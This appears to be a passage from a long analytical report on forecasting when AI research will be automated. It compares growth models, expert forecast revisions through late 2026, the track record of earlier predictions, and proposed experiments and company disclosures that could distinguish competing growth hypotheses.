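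The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed shape of growth. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming that time horizons grow exponentially, rather than at an accelerating rate, delayed the predicted date of full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Assuming exponential growth with the more recent doubling time of about four months moved the date up to 2030.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added methods that don't depend on time horizons. The method they favour uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an uplift of 20 would be equivalent to full automation. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a forecast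 of May 2028. If the true uplift in August was 1.3, the forecast becomes early 2029. An error in the starting uplift has a moderate effect on this forecast, but the method relies partly on staff surveys, which have a poor record.

### A model that cannot explode

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa objected that one of the 33, the rate at which time-horizon doublings get easier, could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. His model leaves time horizons out and uses two equations:

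dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · ln(CS/E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. E is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%, and v measures how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute.

When AI automates a fraction f of tasks, people work only on the rest, so their labour counts 1/(1 − f) times as much, as in Amdahl's law. At 99% automation, it counts 100 times as much. Research output scales with labour to the power α, which is between about 0.1 and 0.35 in Kwa's ranges, so this multiplies output by only 1.6 to 5, and growth in compute contributes more.

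Kwa made several deliberately conservative assumptions. In the model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, compute and staff grow more slowly from 2029, and growth can be faster than exponential only if the inputs also grow faster than exponentially. Even so, the median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as at the start. Software efficiency grows extremely fast, though more slowly than an exponential.

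| Model | Built-in growth shape | What makes a run explode or slow down | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines model | Exponential or accelerating time horizons, plus AI's help with research | Shrinking doubling times cause an explosion, and little can slow it | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | Usually accelerating horizons, adjusted for compute and staff | Research taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |
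| METR's simpler model | Automated share follows an S-curve | It cannot explode, and harder ideas or slower automation delay it most | 99% automation in 2032 |

The last two models have different shapes but give close dates, so a forecast of nearly full automation in the early 2030s does not require superexponential growth. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because Kwa took several parameter ranges from other forecasting models. He also assumed that AI had already automated 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Testing against earlier years is probably impossible, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

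### Positions in late 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led many forecasters to shorten their timelines within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

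| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on levels of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

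These methods share most of their evidence. Each depends on METR's estimate, reports by Anthropic's staff or the company's automation data, so an error in one of those would shift several rows.

The last row also treats METR's finding as certain. Lifland and colleagues read it as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Three months earlier, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Such a surprising finding is evidence against the model, but the finding itself may also be wrong. If METR would always detect a real speed-up of that size, and would mistakenly report one 10% of the time when there was none, a forecaster who started at 4% should end at about 29%. The 10% is a made-up figure, but keeping only the runs that match the finding amounts to assuming that the error rate is zero.

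The team's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Opus 4.6 as reasons for an earlier date.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
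| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would struggle to compete with. If so, a lack of training tasks from the outside world would delay dangerous systems less than many sceptics expect.

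The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn as people do made them much less useful at work. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but on 13 November he said he expected it by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. His view of current models' weaknesses changed less. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

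Ege Erdil, a co-author of the study of returns to software research, expects a slower path. In a debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If the two events roughly coincide, his numbers imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. This would fit the view that today's methods and rapid growth in compute may soon produce such AI, and that progress will slow if they don't.

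Naam made the fullest sceptical case in September, before METR's assessment. He argued that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace, and that better AI may be needed to maintain progress as well as to accelerate it. On this view, AI can do a growing share of research without any explosion, because its work makes up for the easy improvements that researchers have used up. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. His argument implies no lasting acceleration, so METR's finding counts against it if the doubled pace persists, but not if the rise is temporary.

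Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that the findings concern AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superiority in every field. He also tests the staff's reports of uplift, reasoning that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its frontier models.

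OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which is good evidence that self-reports of sevenfold or twelvefold gains are too high. But OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the estimate excludes the speed-up that GPT-5.2 already provided.

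Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is between these two camps. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a useful test because it gave a number for METR's main measure. In January she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

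METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the January median and far below the revision. If 12 hours had been accurate for February, doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 82 hours by December. The comparison is imperfect because the new task suite may be stricter, but Cotra probably reacted too strongly to one noisy measurement. She had said in the same essay that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

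Greenblatt's record is mixed. In August 2025 he wrote that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. He thought it unlikely that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. At the pace METR has recently measured, the 80% horizon would reach one working month in about May 2028, so that forecast could still prove right, though by a narrower margin than he probably expected. He also forecast a much smaller effect of AI on research in 2026 than METR estimated.

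In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI 2027 team found that quantitative measures had advanced during 2025 at about 65% of the pace the team had predicted. Later data raised this estimate to 75%, and by August it was 70% to 90%.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
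| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph first published | 100% of predicted pace | 66% |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the model | 100% of predicted pace | 104% |

The two results for time horizons differ because the published graph contained an error, so the team's prediction can look either slow or accurate depending on which curve is used. In February, AI's effect on research was also behind the scenario's schedule, but after METR's assessment the team calculated that it was five months ahead. That reversal depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

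Most other forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions by experts, superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments), company leaders and himself with later events. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen.

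The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports errors in the same direction on three older benchmarks, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected 88% and the best model scored 81%.

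Many of the misses have one cause. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Other people who hedged this way would have forecast too little progress on nearly every benchmark at once, so their misses are closer to a single mistake than to independent evidence of bias. The record does show that extending the recent trend predicted progress better than assuming either a return to the old pace or the early levelling off that Ge and colleagues projected. But it covers less than two years, and it doesn't show how well extending the trend would work if progress slowed.

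### What expert opinion adds

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if the errors differ. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, twenty experts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but it is probably high, because most rely on METR's horizons, the ECI and a few disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI.

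Forecasters also rely on one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes shortening his timelines further after listening to Christiano, whose words he says carry considerable weight. This is reasonable for Häggström, but someone who counts both forecasts is partly counting Christiano's twice. The burst of revisions in November is similarly much weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be, because METR's assessment prompted so many of them and outsiders could not see most of the data behind it.

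Experts add more when they know something the charts leave out. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that private information had pushed him towards an earlier date. His forecasts did move to earlier dates in 2026, though public benchmarks would have moved them too. Patel's change of mind drew on results in mathematics, which are at least separate from Anthropic's internal measurements. But proofs are easy to check, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about research judgement.

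Erdil and Kokotajlo have access to much the same public evidence, yet one's estimate of the chance of an explosion before 2029 is at least two and a half times the other's. Most of that gap must come from their different views of how research works, such as how much compute it needs and whether skill in AI research carries over to other fields.

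## Tests that would separate the hypotheses

The main hypotheses fit the public record about equally well so far, but they imply different results if one input changes. The predictions below follow from the theory of AI research described earlier. Fixed compute means a constant stock of chips.

| Hypothesis | Successive doubling times | Progress at fixed compute | Tasks that are hard to verify | Effect of adding AI labour |
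|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth from rising inputs | Constant while inputs grow steadily | Keeps slowing | Improve, possibly more slowly | A speed-up that fades |
| Self-sustaining exponential | Constant | Constant doubling time, but longer than today's | Research judgement keeps pace, other fields may lag | A lasting speed-up |
| Superexponential | Shrink | Keeps speeding up | Research judgement keeps pace, other fields may lag | A speed-up that builds on itself |
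| S-curve with a ceiling | Lengthen even while inputs grow | Slows | Level off too, perhaps at another height | Reaches the ceiling sooner without raising it |
| Compute-limited | Lengthen when chip supply slows, recover with it | Slows sharply | Slow down along with other tasks | Little after an initial gain |
| Data-limited | Lengthen as good text and training tasks run out | Nearly as fast as with more chips | Fall further behind | Large only if AI can make useful data and graders |
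| Judgement-limited | Steady on benchmarks, longer for whole research projects | Depends on how fast people make decisions | Improve slowly or stall | Large for routine work, small for research as a whole |

Doubling times alone cannot separate the hypotheses in the first two rows, and they lengthen under several of the others. Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining exponential growth a knife-edge case, because it requires a feedback loop with a strength of exactly 1. If the doubling time stayed constant for many years, steadily rising inputs would therefore be a more likely cause than self-sustaining growth.

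### How soon a slowdown would show

If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold in six months instead of 3.2-fold. A single measurement could not reveal the difference, because METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon spanned a factor of more than six.

A series of measurements is a better test than a single one. The table shows how long a slowdown would have to last for a standard statistical test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The figures are calculated for a case in which METR measures a new leading model every two months, errors are independent, and researchers know the exact pace before the slowdown.

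| Width of each model's interval | Pace halves | Pace falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold, as for Opus 4.6 | 20 months | 32 months |
| 6.5-fold, as for Mythos Preview | 16 months | 26 months |
| 4-fold, as for GPT-5 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 12 months |

More precise measurements would shorten the wait more than more frequent ones. In the Mythos Preview row, measuring a model every month would cut the wait from 16 months to 13, while halving the measurement error would cut it to 10. The real wait could be shorter, because METR tests all models on the same tasks and some of the errors cancel out. It could also be longer, because each new task suite makes results less comparable with earlier ones.

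Acceleration is just as hard to see early. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, horizons after a year would be only 1.4 times as long as with a constant doubling time. After two years, they would be about 14 times as long.

### Fixed compute and growing AI labour

A company could keep a research team's compute for experiments constant while steadily adding AI labour. The result would depend on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows research effort relative to the start, assuming the two inputs have equal weights. Its outer columns correspond roughly to the two conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu.

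| AI labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2 | 10 | 35 |

The last three columns are almost the same when labour doubles, and differ clearly only when it rises tenfold or more. A company could not hire that many extra people for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents. It would have to count the compute the agents use separately from the compute for experiments.

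The acceleration at Anthropic is the closest to such a test so far, but Davidson interprets it as evidence against only the first column.

A short trial would also miss the effect of scale, since some methods help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company adds chips, no matter how much AI labour it has.

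The past cannot show how close reality is to this case. Companies may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips and looked for such methods. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for different methods. A direct test would be to have AI researchers build the best model they can with a fixed amount of training compute, and to repeat this every year at several sizes. The NanoGPT speedrun already does something similar for one very small model.

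### Random budgets for research teams

Records of what companies bought are a poor guide to what each input contributes. A company with a promising method may hire people and buy chips at the same time, and both will appear to have caused its progress. Whitfill and Wu list this among the limits of their study, and their headcounts also include operations and product staff. If their simpler model were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell sharply.

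Random assignment would remove this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, though they warn that this would be expensive. The trial would need far fewer teams if the differences in what they received were large. Suppose compute and labour matter equally, and teams' output typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons. The trial would then need about 63 teams in each group if one group got twice as much compute as the other, but only about 6 in each if it got ten times as much.

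The paper also proposes two cheaper versions. One varies AI labour instead of human labour. The other is a survey of managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would show which input managers find scarcer, but most values of σ imply similar answers for a doubling. Staff surveys also have a poor record. When METR reviewed one by Anthropic, it objected to how the questions were framed and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get, among other things.

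### Research output per unit of effort

If r, the returns to research effort, fell year after year, ideas would be getting harder to find faster than before.

AI labour has made research effort, the denominator of r, harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort as an average across inputs, weighted by spending. They say OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This example assumes that algorithmic efficiency and all the other inputs kept tripling every year. If running AI systems took an average of 1% of research spending over those six months, r would be 0.93, compared with 0.73 at 5% and 0.40 at 20%. The formula is exact only when growth is steady, but in this example r depends heavily on the share of spending that goes to running AI systems, which no company publishes.

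Another test is to count discoveries. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace had increased since language models arrived. Such counts also rise when people spend more time or money searching, so they can measure productivity only if that effort is recorded too.

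Trials that compare two models could test the feedback loop more directly. They would measure whether each ECI point raises research productivity by the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration or only by the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. If individual output varies by a factor of two, a trial comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which is one point higher, would need about 2,600 people in each group to tell 15% from 9%. With models ten points apart, the gains would compound to 4-fold at 15% per point or 2.4-fold at 9%, and about 26 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could expand METR's November pilot, which compared two Claude models on one task, into such a trial.

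### AI teams with and without people

Researchers could test whether human judgement is the limit by comparing AI agents working alone with agents that a person directs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing both with teams of people who have no AI. If human judgement is the limit, directed agents should keep a large advantage even as models improve. An advantage that shrinks with each model generation would mean that people are becoming less necessary.

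The tasks would have to include choosing what to study, because agents may need little direction when a task has a clear goal and an automatic score. Comparisons over several years are difficult, since people's skills vary and human results are harder to reproduce than a model's.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests tracking the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do for each 1% improvement in AI technology. If that percentage dropped to zero while models kept getting cheaper to run, extra AI labour would be held up by the tasks that still needed people.

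### Developers with different amounts of compute

Comparing developers requires no experiment, but they learn from one another, which complicates the comparison, including between American and Chinese companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not data, but they show how much a follower's pace can depend on the leader's.

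A fairer test would follow companies at the frontier, which have less to copy. It would check whether a company's models improved more slowly after a year in which its compute grew more slowly than its rivals'. There are only a few such companies, so a single change of strategy could decide the result.

### A slowdown in chip supply

A chip shortage that halved the growth rate of compute, from more than fourfold a year to about twofold, would provide a natural experiment on whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. If it does, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, the doubling time of horizons would eventually lengthen from 3.6 months to 7.2. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, the growth of effective compute would fall by only about a quarter at Epoch AI's rates, and the doubling time would be about 4.7 months. With intervals as wide as the one for Mythos Preview,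 distinguishing these outcomes would take about two years of measurements.

Companies could also hide a shortage for a while by moving chips from customers to research. In Gan's scenario, the leading developer uses half its compute for capabilities research and 45% to serve customers. Moving all of the customers' share to research would almost double its research compute without new chips, but the company would lose its revenue.

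Local opposition may slow data-centre construction in some places. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Slowdowns that would look like a ceiling

| Cause | Effect on the public record | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark is exhausted | Scores flatten or intervals widen | Harder tasks still separate the models |
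| Some task lengths are harder to pass through than others | Pace changes at a certain horizon | Other measures show no change at that date |
| METR tests a model late or skips it | A gap, then a jump | Later tests of the missing models |
| Companies delay releases or keep models private | Public models improve more slowly | Scores and completion dates for unreleased models |
| A company or government slows development | Doubling times lengthen | Known restrictions, unused chips and a rebound afterwards |

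The time-horizon scale can itself change the pace of growth. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch of the scale below 30 minutes. If there were an unusually hard stretch between, for example, 50 and 200 hours, horizons would grow more slowly there even if models kept improving at the same rate.

A three-month delay in releasing models lowers the public frontier by a factor of 1.8, which is the same shortfall that six months of growth at half the pace would cause. If the delay then stays at three months, the public doubling time soon returns to normal. If the delay keeps growing by one month every two months, the public doubling time becomes twice as long, even though progress inside the companies has not slowed. METR also has limited capacity, so it sometimes tests models late or not at all.

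Deliberate slowdowns are the most important case, because people could mistake a successful pause for AI reaching its limits. Companies might slow down to test for dangerous behaviour, or governments might restrict training, and either would look like the top of an S-curve on a chart of horizons.

A pause caused by a restriction would look different from a true ceiling once the restriction ended. In Gan's model, companies keep adding chips during a pause, and their capacity for research doubles every year. After a two-year pause, progress would restart at four times its earlier pace. At a true ceiling, the extra chips would make little difference. But if the restriction also stopped companies from buying chips, they would have no stockpile to cause a rebound. Observers would then need to know what the rules had prevented, and a flat chart during the restriction would not show whether there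 was a ceiling.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests with public data. Cunningham and colleagues name three large gaps: how fast algorithms improve inside companies, how research spending divides between inputs, and how much AI contributes to discoveries. To separate the hypotheses in the first table, companies would need to report at least:

- training compute, completion dates and scores on a fixed set of tests for all major models, including unreleased ones
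- compute used for final training runs, experiments, internal AI labour and customers
- the number of researchers, separate from other staff
- spending on data and training tasks
- results of the same algorithms at several scales
- deliberate delays and pauses, with the reasons for them.

Companies could fairly easily track some of the 14 measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, such as researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes on compute. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures and possibly publish industry-wide totals. Totals would help to measure the overall trend, but they would hide the differences between companies that several of these tests rely on.

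Companies have a commercial reason to refuse, as Anthropic's redactions show. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could still say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Companies might accept publishing growth rates instead of amounts as a compromise. A company could set its experiment compute, AI labour and algorithmic efficiency to 100 in one quarter and report each later quarter relative to that. Together with the share of spending on each input, this would be enough to estimate r without revealing how many chips the company has or which methods it uses.
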